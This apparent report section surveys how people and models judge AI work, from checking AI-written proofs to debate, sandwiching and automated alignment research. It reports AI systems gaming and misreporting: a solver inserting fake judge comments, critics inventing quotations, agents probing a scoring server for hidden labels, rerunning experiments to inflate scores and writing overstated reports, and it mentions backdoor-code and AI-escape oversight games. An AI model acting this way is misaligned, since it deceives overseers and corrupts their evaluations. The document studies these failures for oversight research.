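Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) that standards of understanding have changed before. The original proof of the classification of finite simple groups filled thousands of pages, more than any individual can fully absorb. He expects groups of mathematicians to interpret AI proofs afterwards, as they do with human ones. Nguyen and the medallists agree that the goal is understanding, but they disagree about whether it will follow once the proof exists, which a check in Lean can't settle.

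STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has tried to judge understanding directly. Its *Explaining the New Policies* says AI has made it much easier to write papers on important open problems without understanding them. For the 2027 conference, each paper therefore needs a video in which at least one author explains the work. Under the *Author Video Instructions*, reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk alone.

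This standard takes a lot of time to apply. The public list of STOC submissions has 1,665 papers, about twice as many as in each of the previous two years, even though no author may appear on more than five. Watching every video once would take 555 to 833 hours, at 20 to 30 minutes each, though reviewers don't have to watch them. The verdicts may also be unreliable, since some authors understand their work but explain it badly, and others may rehearse an explanation that an AI wrote for them.

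### Proofs in ordinary prose

Most mathematicians still write proofs in prose, which a proof assistant's kernel can't check. Someone has to decide whether each step follows from the earlier ones and whether the author has left out a case.

*Hard2Verify* shows how long this can take. Its 52 annotators, two-thirds of whom had at least a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field, graded 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to recent olympiad problems. They could consult the official solutions. On average, grading one solution took 90 minutes and reviewing the grades took another 63. Gemini 2.5 Pro took at most about 15 minutes to write a solution.

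The annotators marked a step as wrong if it contained a mistake or relied on an earlier one. By this rule, 58% of the 1,860 steps were right, but only 42 of the 200 solutions were right from beginning to end. The researchers then had 29 models judge the same solutions. The published rates for four of them correspond to these counts:

| Judge | Correct solutions accepted, out of 42 | Flawed solutions rejected, out of 158 | First mistake located, out of 158 |
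|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 36 | 148 | 99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34 | 143 | 83 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 41 | 93 | 41 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 41 | 26 | 2 |

A judge could reject a flawed solution for the wrong reason, because objecting to any step counted as rejecting the whole solution. When the researchers asked for the first mistake, GPT-5 located it in only 99 of the 158 flawed solutions. The weakest judges accepted almost everything. One open model accepted a step in which Gemini 2.5 Pro proved a claim for one input and then applied it to all inputs.

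An open model with 120 billion parameters judged steps better when it reasoned at length. Its score, an average that penalises a large difference between the true positive and true negative rates, rose from 61 to 75. With a smaller model, taking a majority vote among up to 16 quick verdicts made hardly any difference.

### Were the models better at checking than at writing?

*Hard2Verify* also asked the three models that wrote the solutions to judge their own steps. Each model judged a larger share of its steps correctly than it had written correctly. The researchers take this as a hopeful sign that verifying tends to be easier than generating.

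The comparison favours the judge, though. A judge that accepts every step matches the performer's score without any checking. In general,

share judged correctly − share written correctly = share wrong and rejected − share right and rejected

A judge is therefore right more often than the performers if it rejects more wrong steps than right ones. On the full set of solutions, GPT-4.1 rejected only 14% of the wrong steps, along with 2% of the right ones. Its verdicts were correct on 63% of steps, compared with the 58% that the performers got right, but its balanced accuracy was only 56%.

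GPT-5 did much better on the full set, rejecting 79% of wrong steps and 6% of right ones. But some of the wrong steps were easy to reject once GPT-5 had found the mistake they relied on. The result is therefore good evidence that a strong model's checks are useful, but weaker evidence that checking is easier than writing.

### Experts and AI reviewers on research proofs

First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, tests AI on research problems with no published solutions. According to *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), the organisers created, tested and graded the second set of problems between March and June 2026. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that four AI systems produced 39 submissions on ten problems, and that at least two specialists refereed each submission. For seven of the problems, at least one submission was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions.

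*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) used the referees' reports to count mistakes. It left out one system, whose proofs contained many errors each, and any other proofs on which the referees disagreed. Of the remaining 16 proofs, 13 were flawed, with 24 distinct errors between them. These figures don't measure how often AI proofs are wrong, because the selection removed some of the worst proofs as well as those the referees disagreed on, which are probably among the hardest to judge.

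Producing a submission can cost very little. *ProofCouncil* (2026), which describes one of the more elaborate systems in the test, reports that a single query to GPT-5.5 Pro cost about $12 per problem. These single queries solved four of the nine problems in the comparison, while ProofCouncil solved six. Referees had to read the failed attempts as well as the successful ones. In the third set of problems, released in October 2026, a wrong proof could therefore receive a negative score, while a blank page received zero. This rule gives developers a reason to have their systems withhold doubtful proofs.

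AI reviewers can do some of the reading. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* describes one such reviewer, OSVerify, which found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven papers in which OpenAI announced progress on central problems, including mistakes that OpenAI's own review had missed. Experts confirmed the mistakes, but the main conclusions held after revision.

In another case from *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), GPT-6 Pro repaired a proof after OSVerify had found a major error. Three more AI reviews found nothing wrong, but then OSVerify found another error that invalidated the proof. These are individual cases, so they can't show how often AI reviewers miss errors or raise false alarms.

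In a rough test reported in *SnapJudge* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol rated the severity of mistakes in 17 proofs in which reviewers had pointed out a flaw and 13 that reviewers had described as correct. It gave a randomly chosen flawed proof a worse rating than a randomly chosen correct one 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is useful for deciding which proofs to read first, but it wouldn't justify accepting a proof unread.

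Developers can avoid reading proofs by checking only final answers against a key, but keys contain mistakes. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) cites a review by Epoch AI that found errors in 42% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of 350 hard mathematics problems whose answers a program can check.

### Passing tests and satisfying maintainers

The most common machine check for software is a test suite, which runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. Leangineering's *I built the RealWorld app in Lean 4* (2026) describes a blogging website whose author defined success as passing two official test suites. One sends requests to the server and checks the replies, and the other clicks through the site in a browser. The finished site passed both, but the author considered it only "somewhat" ready for real use.

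A project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept and have to work with them afterwards, also care whether they can understand the code, whether it fits the rest of the project, and whether it will break when other parts change. Tests measure little of this. A maintainer might reject a correct program because it is as hard to read as the trained model's programs in the experiment by Wen and colleagues, and her reasons may be difficult to turn into a test.

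Some of these problems appear only months later, so researchers look for signs of them in a project's history. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later undid didn't rise.

This is some evidence against a large increase in serious, obvious faults. But reversions include only the faults that somebody notices and fixes by undoing the whole change. They don't include faults that a developer corrects with another change, or clumsy code that a developer works around.

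The rate of reversions can also stay the same while quality falls. Suppose a team used to make 100 changes a month, ten of them faulty, and reverted half of the faulty ones. It now makes 200 changes, 30 of them faulty, but the reviewers have less time for each change and the team reverts only a third of the faulty ones:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | 100 | 200 |
| Faulty changes | 10 | 30 |
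| Reverted | 5 | 10 |
| Share reverted | 5% | 5% |
| Faulty changes left in place | 5 | 20 |

These numbers are invented, and the firm's code may have been just as good as before. To find out, researchers could ask experienced maintainers to review a random sample of old and new changes without telling them which were which. That would take far more work than counting reversions.

### Proving a property of a program

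A formal proof can settle a claim such as "no input crashes this program", which tests can't do. Such proofs used to take too much work for most software. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. Anthropic worked with a partner, Theorem, on the project. In some cases, Claude had to fix bugs it found before it could prove the property.

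One of the libraries is for RISC-V computer chips. The proof shows that single-threaded test programs built from it can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Attackers often exploit memory errors, which happen when a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't. For the inputs it covers, the proof is much stronger evidence than any number of tests. But it doesn't cover longer inputs or programs that run several threads at once. It also doesn't show that the programs' results are right, since a program that always prints 0 can be free of memory errors too.

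The proof may also be about a simplified version of the software. The Lean website describes how Amazon's cloud division, AWS, verifies Cedar, a language for rules about who may access what. Engineers write a model of Cedar in Lean and prove security properties of the model. They then run the model and the real code on the same inputs and compare the results. Only these tests link the proof to the code that customers use.

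As with the Riemann hypothesis, people still have to decide whether the formal statement captures what they want. This can be harder for software, because users often can't list everything they want from a program. "No memory errors" can be defined formally, but nobody has a formal definition of maintainable code, and no program can reliably score the quality of research.

The same piece of work can therefore be easy to judge by one standard and hard to judge by another. A kernel can check in minutes whether a proof is valid, but mathematicians may need years to work out what they can learn from it. When a developer trains a model on the kernel's results, a valid proof that nobody can follow gets the same reward as a clear one. A developer who also wants clear proofs needs a judge who can recognise clarity.

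## People judging work beyond their own expertise

A supervisor who lacks the expertise to judge a piece of work and has no automatic way to check it can ask an AI model for help. To find out whether this help makes her verdicts more accurate, researchers need someone who knows the right verdicts. In *sandwiching*, an experimental design that Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, experts fill that role. Non-experts try to get reliable work out of a model that knows more than they do, without help from the experts, who score the result at the end. The name refers to the model's ability, which lies between that of the non-experts and that of the experts.

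In Cotra's example, people with no medical training try to make a language model give only sound medical advice. They are not allowed to ask a doctor or consult the medical literature. Doctors check the advice only afterwards.

The design separates the difficulty of doing a task from the difficulty of judging it because the task stays the same while the judge changes. If non-experts judge a set of answers with 60% accuracy on their own and 75% with help, and experts reach 90%, those differences can't come from how hard the questions are to answer.

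Bowman and colleagues ran the first trial in 2022. Five people answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and another five answered questions about 5,000-word stories from QuALITY, with five minutes per question. They could chat with a 52-billion-parameter model that often made mistakes.

| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best result | 65.6% | 66.9% |
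| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The model's help closed 55% of the gap between unaided people and experts on MMLU, and 63% on QuALITY. The participants did better than the model, so they weren't simply copying it. Some checked whether the model would contradict itself by asking about each option as a separate true-or-false question in a new conversation. Participants learned to trust its facts more than its arithmetic.

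The trial was easier than real supervision. An answer key replaced the experts, and participants saw the right answer after each question, which helped them learn which tactics worked. The researchers left out one person from each group who did too well without help to count as a non-expert. The participants also chose answers themselves instead of marking someone else's, so the trial mixed performing with judging.

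Help also made people more confident. On MMLU their average confidence rose from 54% to 80%, slightly above their accuracy. When the group's combined confidence was at its maximum of 99%, only 81% of its answers were right. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes the general difficulty of helping judges who can see the output of a system they know is usually right.

Later work has kept the same roles. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), a user who knows little about software development guides a model, and an expert who took no part then compares the final document with what the user wanted.

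### Noticing a flaw and putting it into words

A model can also help by criticising an answer. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models to criticise summaries of one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. People looked for flaws in summaries, without help or with eight criticisms from the model. Some summaries contained a flaw that their writer had planted and tried to hide.

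People found the planted flaws 45% of the time with help and 27% without. With help, they also made more criticisms overall, but the writers considered about the same share valid (71% with help, 73% without), so the help did more than increase the number of criticisms.

Saunders and colleagues distinguished three abilities: producing an answer, telling good answers from bad ones, and stating the flaw in words. To measure them on one scale, they looked at how good a summary each ability could deliver:

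- **Producing:** the model writes one summary.
- **Discriminating:** the model writes two, and the researchers keep the one it rates as less likely to be flawed.
- **Criticising:** the model writes two and criticises both. People assess the criticisms, and the researchers keep the summary with the less serious valid one.

Suppose these methods deliver a good summary 50%, 70% and 60% of the time, respectively. The model's ability to tell good summaries from bad ones then raises the rate by 20 percentage points, but a person who relies on its criticisms raises it by only 10.

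In the experiments, models were better at discriminating and criticising than at producing, except on tasks they couldn't do at all. They were better at discriminating than criticising for summaries and logic puzzles, but better at criticising for addition and reading comprehension. One advantage of criticising is that people reject invalid criticisms, so a model can offer some that may be wrong. For summaries, the gap between discriminating and criticising didn't shrink as models got larger.

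This gap means that a person shouldn't take a model's failure to point out a flaw as evidence that there is none. Saunders and colleagues suggest that the model might recognise the style of a careless writer and expect a bad summary without knowing what is wrong with it, in which case it wouldn't be hiding anything. A criticism doesn't prove that there is a flaw either, because these models wrote criticisms whenever the researchers asked for them, even of perfect summaries.

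Larger models wrote summaries whose flaws were harder to find, but they were also better at criticising their own work. This is encouraging, although people needed at most about ten minutes to evaluate a summary, so the task was not really beyond their ability.

### How a debate is meant to work

A critic can be wrong or misleading too. Debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, therefore has two equally capable models argue against each other in front of a weaker judge. In an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI risk, the researcher Beth Barnes described two models that each propose a travel destination and then criticise the proposals. A dispute about one destination might go like this:

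1. The first model claims that a week in Lisbon would cost less than €900, and the second denies it.
2. The first model divides the cost into €200 for flights, €350 for a hotel and €300 for food.
3. The second model accepts the flights and food but disputes the hotel.
4. The first model says that the hotel charges €50 a night, and the second says €80.
5. The judge looks up the price.

The judge has to check only one price, because the models have agreed on everything else. This spares the judge even more work when the argument is long. If each claim divides into ten smaller ones, six choices are enough to reach one step out of a million. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes this as following a limited path through ever simpler problems until the models reach one that a person can judge.

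Debate favours the truth only if it is harder to lie convincingly than to expose a lie. The models must also really compete, since two models that cooperate could deceive the judge.

Most experiments use a simpler version, in which the models exchange a few short speeches and the judge picks a side. Researchers often compare it with *consultancy*, where a single model argues for an answer that may be wrong.

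### Debates with human judges

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged factual claims about COVID-19. Debate improved their accuracy by 6.9%, while consultancy reduced it by 1.3%.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose scientific and technical topics that few people know much about, such as supersonic aircraft. Participants picked one of two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and picked again. About half the participants started with a false belief about the topic in general.

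Among the 92 people in the debate group, accuracy rose from 41.3% (38 people) before the debate to 57.6% (53 people) after it. Among the 80 people in the consultancy group, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after consultancy. The debate group's improvement is unlikely to be chance, but the group started below 50%, and its final score isn't clearly better than guessing. The final difference of about nine points between the two groups could also be chance.

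Combining several people's verdicts helped. When the researchers weighted each vote by the person's confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Having people discuss the debate with one another brought no further improvement.

Carro and colleagues also used models as judges, with mixed results:

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
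| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only GPT-5.2's improvement and Gemma's decline were statistically significant. The researchers suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack. Most of these models probably had the relevant information already, so they had little to gain. That fits earlier experiments, in which debate worked best when the debaters could read a text the judge couldn't.

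### When a weaker model benefits from a critic

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate when the judge could see everything. One model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution. A weaker model then judged the solution. In the consultancy version, the first model defended its solution with no critic.

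The researchers scored judges by the average of two F1 scores, one for right answers and one for wrong ones, so a judge gained little by accepting everything. They also read samples of the transcripts to see how often judges who reached the right verdict had checked the solution for themselves:

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate over consultancy | Judge checked, consultancy → debate |
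|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 7.3 or 14.0 points, depending on the prompt | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 points | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 points (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

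In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often just summarised the critic's opinion. With only five pairings, the researchers can't tell which of these conditions matters more, or whether both reflect stronger models.

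Nearly all the gain came from the critic's first speech, and further rebuttals made no measurable difference. The successful judges scored within three points of the critic, so they could have done about as well by copying its verdict. But this critic was free to give its own verdict, and copying would work poorly with a deceptive one.

Some judges may do better when models collaborate instead of debating. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two models work through their disagreement together. The weakest judges did 6.3% better with this method than with debate, but stronger judges did about 3% worse. A joint answer is easier to follow, but if both models make the same mistake, neither will correct it.

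### Training with a critic

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) used debate to supply the rewards for training. One Gemini model played both a solver, which answered maths problems, and a critic, which attacked the answers. A weaker Gemini model voted eight times on whether each answer was right. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was the remaining share. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

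When they trained the solver without a critic, it learned to exploit the judge by inserting comments into its solutions written as if by the judge or the critic. By 30% of the way through training, it did this about 90% of the time. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell, much as in the experiments on persuasive wrong answers described earlier.

Accuracy peaked at 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with one, and 77.3% when the rewards came from correct answers. Debate therefore recovered 45% of the gap between the first and last of these peaks. The critic added only about two percentage points, but with it accuracy also stayed close to its peak as training continued. This matters to a supervisor without an answer key, because she can't see when accuracy starts to fall and so doesn't know when to stop training.

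The critic learned to exploit the judge too. In early tests it won nearly every time by writing at great length, so the researchers limited it to 150 words. It learned to attack correct solutions even when instructed to confirm them, because it was rewarded only for verdicts against the solver. When the researchers weakened the judge by making it answer briefly without reasoning, the critic invented quotations, and the judge often accepted them. Letting the solver reply made this weakened judge more reliable. Kenton and colleagues expect debate training to teach models to exploit the judge unless developers restrict what the debaters can do.

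They also rewarded a critic for correct verdicts. It learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but was slow to learn how to convince the judge. With the summaries, too, recognising a mistake was easier than communicating it.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) argues that larger or more varied judges don't solve the problem when checking an answer is harder than finding a plausible one. It proposes a different safeguard, in which the judge commits to its own answer before considering the performer's. But people judging work beyond their expertise often can't come up with an answer of their own.

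### As the gap in ability grows

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how oversight changes with the difference in ability between the overseer and the model it oversees. They had models play four games, each with an overseer and an adversary. They gave every model an Elo rating in each role, the kind of rating used for the chess puzzles, and compared these with the model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' replies.

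They expected a model's rating in a game to stay flat while the model is too weak to play, rise with general ability, and level off once it masters the game. In debate, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters didn't win more often, which is unsurprising because each debater faced an equally capable opponent.

The game about code separates the two difficulties more directly. The adversary had to hide a malicious change in a program that still passed its tests, and the overseer had to spot it. Stronger adversaries won more often, but only because more of their changes worked. Working changes from stronger models were no more likely to fool the overseer than those from weaker ones. Ability made the task easier to perform without making the result harder to judge, whereas in the experiments with maths problems, strong performers' wrong answers were harder to judge.

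Engels and colleagues then considered a chain in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which in turn oversees the next. Every step has to succeed, so three steps with a 90% chance each succeed together only 73% of the time. Even so, several small steps can be safer than one large one. For a total gap of 400 points in general rating, the researchers estimated the chance of success with the best number of steps:

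| Game | What the overseer must do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right side | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the impostor in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a malicious change in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-play | 9.4% |

Debate has the highest success rate, but a judge guessing at random would be right 50% of the time, so the estimated benefit of oversight is tiny. In the other games, random play almost never wins. The estimates come from straight lines fitted to the game results, and the adversaries were ordinary models told to deceive, so the exact numbers are of little use for predicting how oversight of future systems will go. But success generally fell as the gap grew.

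### Flaws that no single step reveals

Debate relies on a debater who can lead the judge to the faulty step. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano tested debate with people as both debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate, a problem they called *obfuscated arguments*.

Suppose a debater claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two secret 300-digit primes. The honest debater can run a fast test showing that the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, and the judge doesn't understand it. The dishonest debater divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false but has to guess which. After the honest debater has made many more guesses, only one possible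 factor is left. The judge divides by it, finds a remainder and sides with the dishonest debater.

The judge can't solve this by rejecting every long argument, because many sound arguments are long too. She can't rely on each step looking safe either. If a thousand independent steps are each 99.9% likely to be right, the chance that all of them are right is only 37%. (Safety assessments face a related problem when many pieces of evidence share one mistake.)

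In 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a reply, a version of debate in which one debater divides a claim into smaller ones and the other estimates how likely each is to be true, instead of having to find the false one. They proved that an honest debater can win without doing far more computation than its opponent, but only if the argument is stable, meaning that the outcome doesn't depend on tiny changes in those estimates. It isn't clear how many real arguments meet this condition. Tests with one or two short speeches can't settle this, because the debaters don't follow a long argument down to a single step.

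### When no expert can score the result

Sandwiching requires experts or a trusted answer key. Carro and colleagues wrote the true and false statements for their experiments themselves, and no specialists in the relevant fields checked them. For work beyond every expert, nobody could tell whether an assisted non-expert had reached the right verdict.

*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) offers a partial reply for questions that no single expert can answer. An expert may still know that one option is wrong. Suppose each question has four options, and an expert rules out one of the three wrong ones at random. A model that answers wrongly will choose the ruled-out option a third of the time, so

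accuracy = 1 − 3 × (share of answers that experts have ruled out)

If experts have ruled out 10% of the model's answers, its accuracy is about 70%, even though nobody knows the right answer to any question. But this still requires experts who can reliably rule out an answer.

Bowman and colleagues hope that non-experts can reliably get a method to work at the first attempt, on many kinds of task and with increasingly capable models, which would give researchers some reason to trust it where no expert can check. This extrapolation could fail. Kenton and colleagues note that their judge and debaters had similar designs and training, whereas people overseeing a far more capable AI might make different kinds of mistakes.

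Some questions may also never narrow to a point that a person can check. Saunders and colleagues give the example of how to solve climate change. Judging an answer may require answering complex economic questions, which may depend on predictions about the effects of climate change.

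## AI doing alignment research

Developers have begun to give alignment research to AI agents. So far, the agents have been much more successful when a program can score the result than when people have to assess a paper or an argument.

### A research problem with a score

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes how nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 searched for better methods of weak-to-strong training. A model with 0.5 billion parameters labelled which of two chatbot replies was better, and a 4-billion-parameter model learned from these error-prone labels. The agents tried to recover as much as possible of the gap between the smaller model's performance and the performance the larger model would reach if trained on correct labels.

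Each agent had its own workspace for training models, and all nine shared findings and code. They sent predictions to a server, which returned the share of the gap recovered but never the correct labels.

Two of the researchers had first spent seven days tuning four earlier methods, the best of which recovered 23% of the gap. The agents recovered 97% in five days, using 800 hours of agent time at a cost of about $18,000. Each agent started from a different, deliberately vague suggestion. In a run without these suggestions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas, but Anthropic reports that they still recovered almost three times as much as the researchers had.

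One of the agents' methods has the untrained strong model judge each pair of replies, with the question worded several ways and the replies shown in both orders. It uses these judgments to estimate how likely each weak label is to be wrong, corrects the labels, trains the strong model on them, and repeats the process with the trained model's judgments. This method recovered 78% of the gap. Wen and colleagues say that understanding and checking the agents' methods took them far less time than inventing them would have. The server had already done much of the judging by measuring whether each method worked.

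The agents' best method also recovered 94% of the gap on judging maths solutions and 47% on judging code. The second-best recovered 75% on maths but made the code results worse. Anthropic then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, and the score rose by half a point, which is within the noise. (Anthropic's summary calls the method it tried the agents' most effective, but the technical report identifies it as the one that had recovered 78%.) This single trial is weak evidence that the agents' methods fail on large models, but there is no evidence yet that the methods work at that scale.

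### How the agents gamed the score

The agents also raised the score in ways none of the researchers had predicted. In maths, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it could ignore the weak model's labels. In coding, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge. They also worked out which solutions came from the same model and which models were usually right.

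Some agents used the server to discover the correct labels. Suppose a test has 1,000 pairs of replies, and the floor and ceiling are ten percentage points apart. If an agent changes one wrong prediction to the right one, accuracy rises by 0.1 points and the share of the gap recovered rises by one point. By changing one prediction at a time, the agent can learn the label of any pair. The agents did this for the five predictions they were least sure of.

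Anthropic says it detected and disqualified entries like these. Limiting submissions stopped them only when the limit was very strict, at around ten in hundreds of hours of work. The 97% is probably still somewhat too high, because the agents could repeatedly try methods on the same test and keep whichever scored best. The results on maths and code are better evidence that the methods work, although the researchers adjusted some settings for the new tasks.

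A harder test of the same kind would not have exposed all the shortcuts. The researchers had set aside more difficult maths and coding problems to expose them, but the shortcuts worked on those too.

### Ten alignment failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents several scores to improve at once. They chose ten kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving people under pressure, giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs and complying with disguised harmful requests. For each one, five Claude Opus 4.8 agents spent up to 48 hours looking for a way to retrain a small open model. Each attempt could use about 30 minutes of training.

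For each benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the distance to a perfect score a method had closed:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

They combined three to five benchmarks by taking the geometric mean of these shares. If a method closes 90% of the distance on one of two benchmarks and 10% on the other, the ordinary average is 50%, but the geometric mean is 30%. A method that makes no improvement on one benchmark scores zero overall. An agent therefore gains little by learning the quirks of a single test.

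For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Selected methods worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and they usually worked in simulated conversations where another model tried to provoke the misbehaviour. When agents worked on only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over.

The researchers also gave 28 people with experience in AI safety up to eight hours to propose methods. The participants submitted ideas for seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the participants could not test and revise their ideas, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts.

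The methods that produced the improvements may also have weakened the models' general abilities. The researchers rejected methods that clearly did so, but their tests were so small that a method could pass despite a drop of up to about 11 to 13 percentage points. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Any one of these drops could be due to chance, but chance is a less likely explanation for all ten.

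A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods as attempts to cheat. In 26 cases, the agent had rerun the same method, hoping to get a higher score by chance. Other agents imitated a benchmark in their training data or disguised a forbidden plan. None of these attempts became the reported method for any failure. The monitor was itself Claude Opus 4.8, so it may have missed tricks that the agents also failed to recognise as cheating.

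In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the slightly stronger Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet received most of its alignment training. The best alignment score was 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. This time the agent was optimising its results in the simulated conversations, so those results were no longer an independent check.

### Papers marked by people who knew the question

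*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on research that has no automatic score. It took one question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and time on rented processors to write its own paper on each question. The researchers behind the original papers then marked the agent's papers as conference reviewers would. They gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

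The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty processor set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments. The original authors thought that the agents' first ideas resembled their own, but the agents dropped these ideas after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data and never changed direction again. One agent was studying how to detect when new data differ from a model's usual data. After a few of the model's internal signals did not help, it concluded that none would, which Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called "a huge leap". Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

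The agents also had copies of the model review their drafts, and these reviewers never recommended acceptance. They raised many of the experts' objections but mixed them with minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that models may be better at judging research than at producing it. However, both papers were bad, so the experiment measured only how often the reviewers reject bad papers, and a reviewer that rejects everything would have done just as well.

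The human experts were confident in their verdicts. So these tasks, though hard to perform and without clear criteria of success, were fairly easy to judge, at least for people who had spent months on the same question. Few projects have such judges. Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments in which NeurIPS sent the same papers to two committees. The results implied that a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

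The experiment is far from conclusive, because it produced only two papers and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol revealed similar weaknesses. Claude Opus 4.8 also powered the successful agents in the August study. The lack of a score may explain part of the difference, because an agent can use a score to check after every attempt whether it is making progress. But the two studies also used different questions, tools and numbers of attempts.

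### Write-ups that overstate the result

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of processor time to invent a new training technique. The researchers compared the results with a recent human invention that the agents hadn't seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but this fell to 15% after the researchers allowed for its slower training. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

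The models' own write-ups made their work look better than it was. Both models had repeated almost identical training runs, which can make a useless method look good by chance. The transcripts show that both knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them. Both also presented their methods as newer than they were.

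The write-ups gave exact scores, but anyone who read only them would have misunderstood what the methods contributed. The newer GPT-6 Astra scored higher, but the human paper was probably in its training data. It rebuilt part of the published method without disclosing that it had done so.

Kirgis and colleagues found none of this in their finished papers. Their agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence contradicted those claims, and the main agent caught all five cases where a helper misreported a result. Even GPT-5.6 Sol, which inflated its scores for Epoch AI, reported a negative finding honestly in the repeat experiment. Having a score to raise may have encouraged the inflation, but one run of each kind is too little evidence to establish that.

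### One researcher's experience

In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published by Redwood Research in April 2026, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt describes similar problems in his own work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. He writes that the models often oversold their work, played down problems and stopped early while claiming to have finished, mostly on tasks that were large, difficult or hard to check with a program. For example, when he asked Opus 4.5 to reproduce a published experiment and test some variations, it often skipped substantial parts without saying so in its report. When he asked a model that had skipped work whether it had followed all the instructions, it typically admitted at once that it hadn't.

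Greenblatt also had other copies of the model review the work. They handled fairly simple cases, but misleading write-ups sometimes fooled them, occasionally even when he had told them exactly what kind of cheating to look for. Their ratings could be a poor guide to real progress, partly because runs in which the model cheated looked better despite achieving less.

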